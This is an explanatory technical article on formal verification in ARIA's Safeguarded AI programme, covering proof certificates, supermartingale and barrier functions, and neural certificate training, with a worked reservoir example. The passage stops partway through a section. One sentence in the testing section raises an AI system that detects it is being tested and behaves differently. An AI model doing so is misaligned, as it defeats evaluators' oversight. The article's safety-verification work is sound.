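# Formal methods in Safeguarded AI: proof certificates, runtime verifiers and probabilistic shields for AI controllers

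## What Safeguarded AI set out to check, and the terms needed

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. ARIA launched it in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page puts its backing at £59m. The programme initially focused on AI systems for settings where mistakes can do serious harm, such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. ARIA promised safety guarantees for AI of the kind people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. To provide them, Dalrymple (2024) proposed in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, that operators should deploy an AI system in a critical setting only after a computer has checked a proof that the probability of harm is below a set limit. Nora Ammann, who later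 took over as director, has turned the programme towards software tools and cybersecurity, but the methods Dalrymple listed remain the main candidates for proving anything about an AI that controls a physical process.

### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple called his arrangement a "gatekeeper". It does most of its work before the AI acts, although the name suggests a guard who watches the AI as it acts.

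The process starts with several copies of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of the day. Developers adapt some of the copies to help people write a world model and a specification. The world model describes mathematically how the environment responds to what the AI does. The specification states precisely what behaviour is acceptable, usually with an upper limit on the probability of violating it. Some of these copies talk with the people who will bear the risks and receive the benefits, and draft parts of the specification from what those people agree on. Others draft parts of the world model from conversations with scientists, published papers and measurements. Every draft goes into a version control system, which tracks changes, and human reviewers audit each change.

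Another copy becomes the controller, or policy, which is the system that chooses actions from what it observes. Developers train it to do its job well and to be easy to prove things about. Another AI system then searches for an argument that the controller meets the specification in the world model. It writes the argument as a proof certificate, which is data that lets a simple program check the claim without repeating the search. Finally, a proof checker, itself a formally verified program, reads the certificate. The operators deploy the controller only if the checker accepts the certificate. Otherwise, the search or the training continues.

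Dalrymple wanted to use powerful AI systems whose inner workings nobody understands, and the certificate makes that tolerable. A bad proof searcher can waste time, but it cannot get a false claim past a correct checker, so nobody has to trust the searcher. The checker takes the world model and the specification as given, however, so it cannot catch a mistake in either. Dalrymple therefore planned to have humans audit both, and to have AI assistants of roughly human ability draft them. The AI used for proof search could be much stronger.

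Three months after the first version of the thesis, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) placed the proposal in a wider family of approaches, each with a world model, a specification and a verifier, which works out how well the controller meets the specification in the world model. The paper also explained why the world model is hard to do without. A verifier that examines only the controller can establish facts about inputs and outputs, for example that a small change to a camera image does not change an image classifier's output. Whether anybody gets hurt depends on what happens after the output, so a proof about harm needs a description of the world.

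### A reservoir as a running example

A town reservoir illustrates these terms. Its level ranges from 0 to 10 and starts at 5. Level 0 is failure, since the town has no water, and level 10 ends the task. At each step the controller chooses strong or cheap pumping, and the level then rises or falls by one. The probability of a rise is 0.8 with strong pumping and 0.6 with cheap pumping. Strong pumping costs more, so a controller that learns to save money will come to favour the cheap setting unless something prevents it.

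This description is a complete world model. It is called a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a known probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier states don't change these probabilities. For example, a reservoir at level 4 behaves the same way whether the water has been rising or falling.

For a controller that always pumps cheaply, the probability of failure takes a few lines to work out. Write f(x) for the probability of ever reaching level 0 from level x. Then f(0) = 1 and f(10) = 0, and at every level in between

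f(x) = 0.6 f(x + 1) + 0.4 f(x − 1).

Rearranging gives f(x) − f(x + 1) = (2/3) (f(x − 1) − f(x)). In words, each step up the reservoir reduces the risk by two thirds as much as the step below it did. The ten reductions between level 0 and level 10 must add up to 1, and the five between level 5 and level 10 add up to f(5). This gives

f(5) = (2/3)⁵ / (1 + (2/3)⁵) ≈ 0.116.

A controller that always pumps cheaply therefore fails 11.6% of the time. For one that always pumps strongly, replacing 2/3 with 1/4 gives a failure probability of 1 in 1,025, or just under 0.1%.

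A specification for the reservoir might allow at most a 5% probability of ever reaching level 0. Engineers write such requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time, such as "never enter an unsafe state" or "eventually finish". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest probabilistic computation tree logic, a version that can also state limits on probabilities. In simplified notation, the reservoir requirement is P ≤ 0.05 (eventually, level = 0). Always pumping cheaply breaks this limit, while always pumping strongly meets it. A useful controller would probably pump cheaply when the water is high and strongly when it is low, and the designer would like to know how cheaply it can run without breaking the limit.

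Real systems are harder to model and verify than the reservoir. The reservoir has eleven states and two actions, whereas a power grid has quantities that vary continuously, and its controller may be a neural network with millions of parameters, so nobody can write one equation per state and solve them. The probabilities may also be unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this in their formal definition by letting a world model return a set of probability distributions for a given state and action instead of a single one. If the engineers knew only that cheap pumping works between 55% and 65% of the time, the set would cover every probability in that range, and a verifier would have to prove its claim for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same treatment for human behaviour, which nobody can model both accurately and legibly.

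### What a proof would add to a test

AI developers mostly rely on testing. In an evaluation, they run a model on a finite set of prompts or situations and estimate how often it does something unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Dalrymple asked instead for a statement that, for every condition C in a family I of plausible initial conditions for the environment, the probability that the system follows an unsafe trajectory from C is at most p. The family I may be infinite, and a trajectory is the sequence of states that the environment goes through.

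Suppose the reservoir's controller always pumps cheaply and may take over at any level from 3 to 7. A tester who tries the five starting levels equally often will find a failure rate of around 13.9%. That average is accurate, but it is little help to a town that starts at level 3, where the failure rate is 28.4%. In a guarantee of Dalrymple's form, p could not be lower than 28.4%.

A tester can try each of five starting levels, but any finite number of tests leaves almost every member of an infinite family untried. Extending the results from the tested cases to the untested ones requires an argument about how the system behaves, whether or not anyone writes it down.

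Testing within a single environment also takes more runs as the permitted probability of failure shrinks. If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability that n runs in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this falls below 5% after 299 runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number for prompts to a language model. For p = 1 in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 runs. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, cites aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For that limit, the same calculation requires three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

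A controller that only just meets its limit is harder still to certify by testing. Always pumping strongly has a true failure rate of 1 in 1,025, which narrowly meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. To show this from clean runs alone, a tester needs 2,995 of them in a row, and the controller would achieve that only about 5% of the time. A test that tolerates some failures can separate the two rates, but needs more than ten million runs to do so reliably. Solving the equation for f(x) determines exactly whether the controller meets the limit, provided that the world model is right.

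All these calculations assume that the tests resemble the conditions of use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without its test driver intervening, and infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is a little generous, since a car that fails exactly that often would complete the million miles without a failure 37% of the time. They worry that other drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, in which case the test miles would no longer represent real traffic.

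Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts a number on this problem for a system whose bad behaviour depends on some condition that is rare in testing and common in use. One of the examples is a car that developers tested mostly on clear roads and sold to somebody who lives in the snow. Let ε be the share of tests with snow, δ the share of the owner's trips with snow, L the difference that snow makes to the expected loss (on a scale from 0 to 1), and m the number of tests. Then, for at least some systems, any estimate of the owner's risk will be off by an average of at least

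(δL/4) (1 − ε)ᵐ.

If it snows in 1 test out of 10,000, the evaluator runs a thousand tests, the owner drives only in snow and the car always fails there, this comes to about 0.23. The result is a worst case, and an evaluator who has thought of snow can test in it. It matters when nobody has thought of the dangerous condition, or when the system can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently.

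Kaur's analysis shows that a clean test result can be strong evidence about common harms but is weak evidence about rare ones. It compares two hypotheses, that a model does harm at a certain rate and that it does so at half that rate. Take AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result on all 520 cuts the odds in favour of that rate to about a fourteenth. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the same result only multiplies the odds by 0.77. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

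Skilled attackers can test a model much more effectively than a fixed list of prompts can. Kaur considers an attack that succeeds nine times in ten against an unsafe model and one time in ten against a safe one. By Kaur's calculation, a single failed attempt then gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Those success rates are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones for rare catastrophic behaviour. The case for proof over testing is therefore strongest where failures are rare and where the conditions of use may differ from those tested. For a fault that appears once in a hundred runs, testing takes less work and is probably good enough.

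Neither method determines p, the acceptable failure probability. *Bounding the Black Box* treats it as a choice for a public authority, comparable to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some accidents in exchange for mobility. Dalrymple likewise left the choice to deliberation among the people affected.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

"Unsafe trajectory" still needs a definition. In the founding thesis Dalrymple gave an example of a specification that compares two versions of events. In one the AI controller runs the system, and in the other it does nothing. The specification requires that

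P (some person is harmed under the AI controller, and the same person is not harmed under doing nothing) < 1/10,000.

Both versions share the same draw of the unknowns, such as the weather, water demand and equipment faults, so a person whom a storm would have injured anyway does not count against the controller. The limit applies to the chance that anyone at all is harmed, so it becomes harder to meet as more people are exposed. It is much stricter than a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each person.

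Using "doing nothing" as the baseline gives odd results in some settings, such as the reservoir. Suppose the level falls by one at every step when the pumps are off. Doing nothing then always empties the reservoir in five steps, and everybody in the town goes without water. The formula counts nobody as harmed by the controller, because everybody would have been harmed anyway. Always pumping cheaply therefore passes with a harm probability of zero, although it leaves the town dry 11.6% of the time. The formula suits an AI that adds a new risk to an otherwise fine situation, but not one that takes over a job people already depend on.

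Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a definition that handles this case better, based on work by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and others. It extends the world model with a default utility, which measures how well things normally go in the given context. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and another action would have led to a better one. If the default for the town is a working water supply, cheap pumping does harm whenever it empties the reservoir and strong pumping would not have. The drawback is that somebody must choose the default. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point and expect it to be difficult to use in a complex world model.

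### Soundness, the trusted base and three routes to a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by how far their answers can be trusted, from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ordinary tests occupy levels 1 and 2, and automated tools that search for bad inputs come a little higher. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, which means the true probability is never higher than the reported one. More generally, a method is sound if it never declares a false claim proved. It may still overestimate the risk or fail to reach an answer. For the controller that always pumps cheaply, a sound verifier could report "at most 15%" or give no answer, but it could not report "at most 10%". Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for a person to read.

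The target in the founding thesis was sound bounds. In a revised text, Dalrymple widened it to levels 7 to 9, which admits methods whose estimates approach the right answer with more computing time, including some that don't show how far off the current estimate is. This was a sensible hedge, given how hard sound bounds are to obtain for large neural networks, but these estimates can be too low when somebody relies on them.

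A sound proof's guarantee depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. This includes the checker, the world model, the specification and the hardware on which the controller runs. If the true probability for cheap pumping is not 0.6, the figure of 11.6% is wrong even though every line of the reservoir calculation is valid. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and their surrounding assumptions as AI takes over more of the proving, and wants people to focus their attention there. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone can write an adequate world model for a setting as open as a hospital.

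Even with a good world model, an ordinary neural network may be safe but behave so irregularly that no proof search finishes. Dalrymple therefore listed three ways to design a controller to be easier to verify.

- Counterexample-guided training prepares a controller for static verification, which means proving a property of the whole system before deployment: whenever the verifier finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, the training loop adds that situation to its data.
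- Runtime verification puts a fast verifier inside the deployed system, where it checks each proposed action before the system carries it out and hands over to a simpler, already verified backup controller if the action fails the check.
- A probabilistic shield uses a Markov decision process to work out which actions carry too high a risk of a later violation, and removes them from the controller's choices while it is still learning.

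## Certificates that bound the probability of failure

A certificate that bounds the probability of failure is a function that assigns a number to every state and meets conditions involving only the current state and the next one. If the conditions hold at every state, a theorem gives a bound that covers whole trajectories, however long they last, so there is no need to solve an equation for every state. Finding a suitable function can be hard, and developers now often train a neural network to serve as one.

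### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

The oldest certificates are for systems without randomness. Control engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system settles at an equilibrium, such as a pendulum hanging at rest. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) compares a Lyapunov function to stored energy. The function has its minimum only at the equilibrium and decreases along every trajectory that starts nearby. The system therefore cannot circle or drift away, since either would require energy it has already lost.

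Computer scientists use a similar idea to prove that a program terminates. A ranking function assigns each program state a non-negative whole number that decreases with every step. The number can only decrease finitely many times, so the program cannot loop forever.

A barrier certificate proves that a system never enters an unsafe region. It is a function h that is non-negative at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and no step of the system may take h from a non-negative value to a negative one. The system therefore stays in states where h is non-negative, none of which are unsafe. The certificate does not prove that the system ever reaches a goal.

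If strong pumping always raised the reservoir's level by one and the controller pumped strongly at levels 1 to 3, water at level 5 could fall to 3 but no lower. The function h(x) = x − 3 would then be a barrier certificate. In the actual example, strong pumping fails one time in five, and five failures in a row empty the reservoir from level 5. The probability of this is only 0.032%, but it is not zero, so no valid certificate can rule it out. Certificates for random systems therefore restrict the average of their next value, and they bound the probability of failure instead of proving that failure is impossible.

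### The supermartingale certificate

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its current value. A gambler's fortune is one if every bet is either fair or favours the casino. A supermartingale certificate is a function V of the state that behaves like this fortune as the system runs. To bound the probability of failure, it must satisfy three conditions:

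- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state x.
- V(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state x.
- At every safe state x, the expected value of V at the next state is at most V(x).

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from x is then at most V(x). Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) give this as a standard result for finite, infinite and continuous state spaces. The bound has no time limit, so it covers a system that runs forever.

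The proof rests on Ville's inequality. In the form that Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, use, it concerns a non-negative supermartingale M that starts at 1. For any δ between 0 and 1,

P (M ever reaches 1/δ or more) ≤ δ.

For example, a gambler who starts with £1, cannot borrow and never gets better than fair odds has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever holding £1,000. To see why, suppose the gambler stops playing on reaching £1/δ. Stopping does not make any bet favourable, so the expected fortune after n bets is still at most £1. Let q be the probability that the gambler has stopped by then. The gambler holds at least £1/δ after stopping and never holds less than £0, so the expected fortune is at least £q/δ. Hence q ≤ δ for every n, so the probability of ever reaching £1/δ is also at most δ.

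To apply this to a controller, start at a state x where V(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. Freeze the system if it reaches an unsafe state, since the third condition does not apply there. Then let

M = V(current state) / V(x).

M starts at 1. It is non-negative by the first condition and a supermartingale by the third. If the system fails, the second condition makes V at least 1, so M is at least 1/V(x). Setting δ = V(x) in Ville's inequality gives

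P (the system ever fails from x) ≤ V(x).

If V(x) is 1 or more, the bound is useless because every probability is at most 1. If V(x) = 0, the expected value of V stays at 0. Since V is never negative, it must then stay at 0 with probability 1, so the system fails with probability 0.

The proof fails unless V is non-negative. If V had no lower limit, it could offset a likely failure with very large negative values elsewhere. Similarly, a gambler with unlimited credit can reach any target with certainty at fair odds by doubling the stake after every loss until a win comes.

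### Certificates for the reservoir

For the controller that always pumps strongly, V(x) = (1/4)ˣ is a certificate. It is positive everywhere and equals 1 at level 0. At levels 1 to 9, the expected next value is

0.8 (1/4)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.2 (1/4)ˣ⁻¹ = (0.2 + 0.8) (1/4)ˣ = (1/4)ˣ,

so the third condition holds with equality. At level 10 the task is over and nothing changes. From level 5, the probability of ever running dry is therefore at most (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024, or about 0.098%. This is below the limit of 1 in 1,000 that is so hard to establish by testing.

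The exact probability of failure is 1 in 1,025. The certificate's bound of 1 in 1,024 is slightly higher because V(10) is small but not zero, which allows for the water falling back after the task has ended. In a reservoir with no upper limit, the same function covers infinitely many levels and the bound is exact.

For always pumping cheaply, (2/3)ˣ passes the same check and gives 13.2%, compared with a true rate of 11.6%. A designer who wants to save money within the 5% limit needs something between the two. Suppose the controller pumps strongly at levels 1 and 2 and cheaply higher up. A certificate for it is

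V(0) = 1, V(1) = 7/23, and V(x) = (3/23) (2/3)ˣ⁻² from level 2 upwards.

This gives V(5) = 8/207, or 3.9%, so the controller meets the limit. Its true failure rate is 3.4%. Pumping strongly only at level 1 would not be enough, because the reservoir would then run dry 7.4% of the time and no valid certificate could prove a lower rate.

All these bounds take the probabilities in the world model as given, but *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) extends the method to probabilities that depend on unknown parameters.

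### Reaching the goal as well as avoiding failure

A controller that somehow held the water at level 5 forever would pass any safety check, but it would never finish the task. For specifications that demand both, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale. It proves that, with probability at least p, the system reaches a target region without entering an unsafe region first. Its conditions are:

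- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- There is a fixed ε > 0 such that V falls by at least ε in expectation at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

The change of scale makes no real difference. Failure still requires V to grow by a factor of at least 1/(1 − p), and Ville's inequality limits the probability of that to 1 − p. The fixed drop ε is new. V is never negative, so it cannot keep losing ε on average forever. With probability 1, the system therefore reaches either the target or a state where V is at least 1/(1 − p). Since the probability of ever reaching such a state is at most 1 − p, the system reaches the target first with probability at least p.

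The function (1/4)ˣ cannot prove this for the reservoir because its expected value never falls, but a slightly flatter function can. For strong pumping and a start at level 5, one such function is V(x) = 3⁵⁻ˣ, which gives V(5) = 1. At levels 1 to 9, the expected next value is 0.8/3 + 0.2 × 3 ≈ 0.867 times the current one. The expected drop is smallest at level 9, about 0.0016, which can serve as ε. For p = 99.5% the unsafe threshold is 200, and V(0) = 243 exceeds it. The reservoir therefore fills without running dry at least 99.5% of the time under this controller. The true figure is 99.9%, and replacing the 3 with a number closer to 4 brings the bound closer to it.

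The method cannot certify avoidance with probability p = 1, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite. Žikelić and colleagues allow p = 1 only when there is no unsafe region.

### Fixed-point certificates for finite models

When the world model is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, the certificate can be a table with one number per state. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) develops such certificates for upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching a chosen set of states, and for expected rewards.

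The Bellman operator, a standard tool for decision processes, can be applied to a table of claimed failure probabilities, one for each state. It puts 1 at the unsafe states and replaces every other entry with the average of the entries one step later. The true failure probabilities form the lowest table that this operator leaves unchanged. The operator preserves order, meaning that raising some entries never lowers any result. By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, if the operator raises no entry of a table, then every entry is at least the true failure probability. The requirement that no entry rises is the supermartingale condition again, but this proof of the bound uses the ordering of tables instead of Ville's inequality.

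When a state has several actions, each action has its own average. If the operator takes the highest average, the table bounds the failure probability of every controller. In the reservoir, the table (2/3)ˣ passes this test. On average, cheap pumping leaves the table's value unchanged, and strong pumping multiplies it by 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 3/2 ≈ 0.83. So no controller starting at level 5 has more than a 13.2% chance of emptying the reservoir. If the operator takes the lowest average instead, the table proves that at least one controller meets the bound.

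Certificates for lower bounds need an extra condition. Suppose a certificate assigns 1 to every level, including level 0, to claim that the reservoir is certain to reach level 10 whatever the controller does. The claim is false because an empty reservoir stays empty. But every entry equals the average of the entries one step later, so the certificate would pass a check that the operator lowers no entry. Chatterjee and colleagues prevent this by adding a ranking function r, which bounds the distance from each state to the target, and requiring r to be finite wherever the claimed probability is positive. At level 0, r must satisfy r(0) ≥ 1 + r(0), which is possible only if r(0) is infinite, so the certificate's entry there must be 0. The certificate then fails the check at level 1, where strong pumping gives an average of 0.8, below the claimed 1.

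With these additions, the certificates are sound and complete for every finite Markov decision process. Completeness means that every true bound has a certificate.

### Temporal-logic properties and the 2026 completeness result

Some specifications concern behaviour that never ends. For example, a reservoir in permanent use might need to return to level 8 or above infinitely often if it drops to level 2 or below infinitely often. Logicians call this a Streett condition on a pair of sets (A, B), where A contains the low levels and B the high ones. A finite list of such pairs can express any omega-regular property, including everything in linear temporal logic, the version of temporal logic without probabilities. To translate a specification into pairs, the verifier runs the system alongside a small automaton that records which parts of the requirement have been met so far.

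Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, work with a certificate for one pair, a Streett supermartingale. It is a non-negative function W with three rules for its expected next value:

- In states that belong to A but not to B, it must fall by at least a fixed amount ε.
- In states that belong to neither set, it must not rise.
- In states that belong to B, it may rise freely.

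W works like a fuel tank. Each visit to A burns fuel and only a visit to B can refill the tank, so the system cannot keep returning to A after its last visit to B. The certificate proves that the condition holds almost surely, that is, with probability 1.

These rules are sound, but some true properties have no certificate that satisfies them. Abate and Ichtchenko show this with an imaginary casino. Each gambler starts with $1 and wins or loses $1 on every toss of a fair coin. Gamblers in debt can keep playing on credit, but they win each toss with probability only (1 − ε)/2, where ε now measures the casino's advantage. Every gambler almost surely ends up in debt for good. With ε = 0.6, the probability of ever getting out of a debt of $w is (1/4)ʷ, the same function as the reservoir's certificate.

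A fair game can include very long winning streaks, and the expected time until a solvent gambler first falls into debt is infinite. If a function decreased by a fixed amount on average at every step before the debt, that time would be finite, so no such function exists. All earlier omega-regular certificates that assign a single number to each state fail on this example for the same reason.

Abate and Ichtchenko, whose work ARIA's programme supported, solved the problem by splitting the proof up. For each pair (A, B), the prover supplies:

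- a region I, shared by all the pairs, with a supermartingale certificate that bounds the probability of ever leaving it.
- a region J inside I, from which the probability of ever returning to A is below some fixed number less than 1.
- a proof that from anywhere in I, the system almost surely goes on to reach B or J, or else leaves I.

A system that stays in I then visits B or J infinitely often. Infinitely many visits to B satisfy the condition. If the system visits J infinitely often, there is at least a fixed positive probability after each visit that it never returns to A, so it almost surely visits A only finitely often. The property therefore holds with probability at least that of staying in I.

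In the casino, I can be the set of all states and J can be the states of debt. Taking W as the gambler's wealth plus one is enough to prove that a solvent gambler eventually reaches J. While the gambler is solvent, W stays constant on average, but each toss lowers it by 1 with probability one half. This chance of a drop replaces the fixed average drop that the older certificates required, which made them fail.

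The completeness theorem covers every omega-regular property. If a property holds with probability p > 0, then for any margin ε > 0 there are certificates that prove it holds with probability at least p − ε. If it holds almost surely, there are certificates that prove it does.

The theorem assumes that the system is a Markov chain, so the controller is already fixed and no choice of action remains. The transition probabilities must not change over time, and the states must be countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whole-number water levels qualify, but positions and voltages that vary continuously do not. The division into regions also works on continuous state spaces, but no complete method exists there for the third item, the proof that the system reaches B or J. Whether the result extends to Markov decision processes is also an open question.

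For plain safety, completeness was already known on all state spaces. The true probability of failure, as a function of the starting state, always satisfies the three conditions for V. But completeness guarantees little in practice, because writing down that function may be as hard as the original problem. Similarly, the 2026 theorem guarantees that omega-regular certificates exist but gives no algorithm for finding them. A search limited to polynomials or small neural networks may still miss a certificate that has neither form.

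### Proofs about parts and proofs about the whole

An electricity grid or a water network has so many parts that it is hard to cover with one certificate. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in the 1980s, lets engineers verify the parts separately. Each part has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Suppose a pumping station guarantees at least 50 litres per second as long as it has power, and a reservoir guarantees that it never runs dry as long as it receives at least 40 litres per second. Since 50 is more than 40, engineers can connect the station to the reservoir and conclude, without examining the combined states of both, that the reservoir never runs dry as long as the station has power.

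*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), also funded by ARIA, puts this into a general mathematical form. Each part needs a proof that a safe state and an acceptable input lead to another safe state, and that every safe state produces an acceptable output. The wiring between the parts needs a proof that their guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply each part's assumption, and that the parts' guarantees imply the guarantee of the whole. The proof for the whole then follows automatically.

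Capucci and Myers also extend the method from yes-or-no statements to Lyapunov functions, where the amounts matter. Let φ be a Lyapunov function for a part that receives a disturbance of size a from outside. The certificate condition has the form

rate of change of φ ≤ α(a) − κ(φ),

where α(a) limits how hard the disturbance can push the part away from its equilibrium and κ(φ) is how fast the part recovers. If the condition holds, a small disturbance causes only a small deviation, which fades once the disturbance stops.

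Suppose one part satisfies φ₁′ ≤ a − φ₁, where the prime denotes the rate of change. Its deviation disturbs a second part, which satisfies φ₂′ ≤ ½φ₁ − φ₂. Adding the two gives

(φ₁ + φ₂)′ ≤ a − ½φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ a − ½(φ₁ + φ₂).

The sum is therefore a Lyapunov function for the pair, with half the recovery rate of each part alone. The other half of the first part's recovery offsets its effect on the second. Capucci and Myers call this allowance "slack". Slacks add up as more parts join, and their total must leave some recovery.

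When parts disturb each other in a loop, the method may fail to produce a certificate. For example, if φ₁′ = 2φ₂ − φ₁ and φ₂′ = 2φ₁ − φ₂, each part is stable alone, but together their deviations grow exponentially. The failure is correct in this case because no certificate for the pair can exist.

The Lyapunov results apply to differential equations without randomness. Capucci and Myers leave the extension to supermartingale certificates for future work, and a network of AI controllers would probably need it. Without it, the simplest option is to add up the failure probabilities of the parts. This is sound if each part's bound holds for any behaviour its neighbours' guarantees allow, but the total grows quickly. For a hundred reservoirs that each run dry with probability at most 1/1,024, the bound on the probability that at least one runs dry is 9.8%.

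### A certificate condition that was wrong

A certificate is reliable only if the theorem behind its conditions is correct, and researchers can get that theorem wrong. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) proposed a condition that was supposed to guarantee that a randomly disturbed system stays safe forever with probability 1. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gave a one-line counterexample.

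A zero-control barrier function h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In a system without randomness, the controller must choose actions that keep h′, the rate of change of h, at or above −h. Then h shrinks no faster than e⁻ᵗ over time t and never reaches zero. The 2020 paper extended this condition to random systems by replacing h′ with the expected rate of change of h.

The counterexample is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a walk that goes up or down by the toss of a fair coin. The safe region is the positive numbers, and h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is 0, which is greater than −x whenever x is positive, so the condition holds. Yet a Brownian motion that starts at 1 has about a 16% chance of being below zero at time 1, and it almost surely crosses zero eventually.

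In the reservoir example too, a condition on the average doesn't guarantee safety. Cheap pumping raises the expected level by 0.2 at every step, more than such a condition would require, but the reservoir still runs dry 11.6% of the time. The rising average does make V(x) = 1 − x/10 a supermartingale certificate, which proves that the probability of failure from level 5 is at most 50%.

The original proof fails because its induction doesn't cover all of time. It divided time into intervals at the moments when h crossed a chosen value, and showed by induction that the system stayed safe throughout each one. But Brownian motion crosses a value infinitely often immediately after first reaching it, so every interval after the first has zero length, and the induction covers only the time up to that first crossing.

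So and colleagues list five later works that had used the guarantee. They also proved a corrected version, in which the push away from the edge must grow without limit as the system approaches it. Even unlimited growth is not always enough. If the noise has constant strength, a push that grows like 1/h can keep the system safe with probability 1, but one that grows like 1/√h still leaves a positive probability of reaching the edge. A real pump has a maximum power, so when noise persists up to the edge, an engineer can at best bound the probability of failure. In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (2022), Nishimura and Hoshino had already proposed a barrier condition that gives such a bound.

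A program that checked the faulty condition perfectly would have approved unsafe controllers. The theorem that links a certificate's conditions to its conclusion is therefore part of the trusted base, unless a computer has checked it too. Chatterjee and colleagues proved the soundness of their fixed-point certificates in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof.

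## Training a neural controller together with its certificate

A few lines of algebra were enough to find certificates for the reservoir. That rarely works for a controller with thousands of weights, so developers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Training doesn't guarantee that the certificate conditions hold at every state, so a verifier must then check that they do.

### The learner-verifier loop

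Suppose the reservoir's level can now be any number from 0 to 10, and a neural network chooses how hard to pump, so that each step raises the level by one with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. A second network computes V from the level. The developers want V to be a reach-avoid supermartingale, which would prove that, with probability at least p, the reservoir fills without first running dry. This requires V to be at least λ = 1/(1 − p) at unsafe states.

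Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, first produces a controller that does the job reasonably well. The learner then samples states and adds up a penalty for every broken condition:

- max(0, V(x) − 1) at each sampled starting state.
- max(0, λ − V(x)) at each sampled unsafe state.
- max(0, E + ε − V(x)) at each sampled state outside the target where V is at most λ. Here E is the average of V over simulated next states and ε is the drop that the certificate needs.

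The remaining condition, V ≥ 0, needs no penalty if the network's last layer cannot output negative numbers.

The loss is the sum of the penalties, and it is zero when the conditions hold at every sampled state. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, reduces the loss by changing the weights in small steps. Suppose that at some point during training V(x) = 3⁵⁻ˣ and the controller pumps at reduced strength at level 4. Then V(4) = 3, but the average next value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2, so the penalty is 1.2 + ε. Training can lower it by reshaping V or by making the controller pump harder. At full strength the average next value is 2.6, and the penalty disappears if ε is small enough. Training can therefore adjust both the controller and the certificate, whereas a developer who freezes the controller before looking for a proof can adjust only the certificate.

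When the loss is low enough, the verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space. If it finds a state where a condition fails, the learner adds this counterexample to the sample and resumes training. If the verifier can't decide whether the conditions hold in some region, it can check that region more finely or send it back for more training. The loop ends when the verifier confirms that the conditions hold everywhere or when time runs out.

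Trainify, which Jin, Tian and colleagues presented in 2022, applies the same principle without a certificate network. It divides the system's possible states into a coarse grid and gives the controller only the current cell, so the controller takes the same action throughout that cell. A model checker, a program that explores every possible behaviour of a finite system, can then check the controlled system. When it finds a violation, Trainify splits the cells involved and trains the controller again.

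### Covering every state with grid cells

A verifier can check infinitely many water levels by dividing them into cells, testing the centre of each, and allowing for how much the condition could change between the centre and the edge.

Lipschitz constants provide this allowance. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most Kd. Write K_V for the certificate's constant, K_π for the controller's and K_f for that of the system's dynamics. At a distance r from the centre of a cell, the controller's action differs from its action at the centre by at most K_π r. Together, the changes in state and action shift the next state by at most K_f (1 + K_π) r. The expected next value of V then changes by at most K_V K_f (1 + K_π) r, and V(x) itself by at most K_V r. So if the expected drop at the centre exceeds

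K_V (K_f (1 + K_π) + 1) r,

V falls in expectation throughout the cell.

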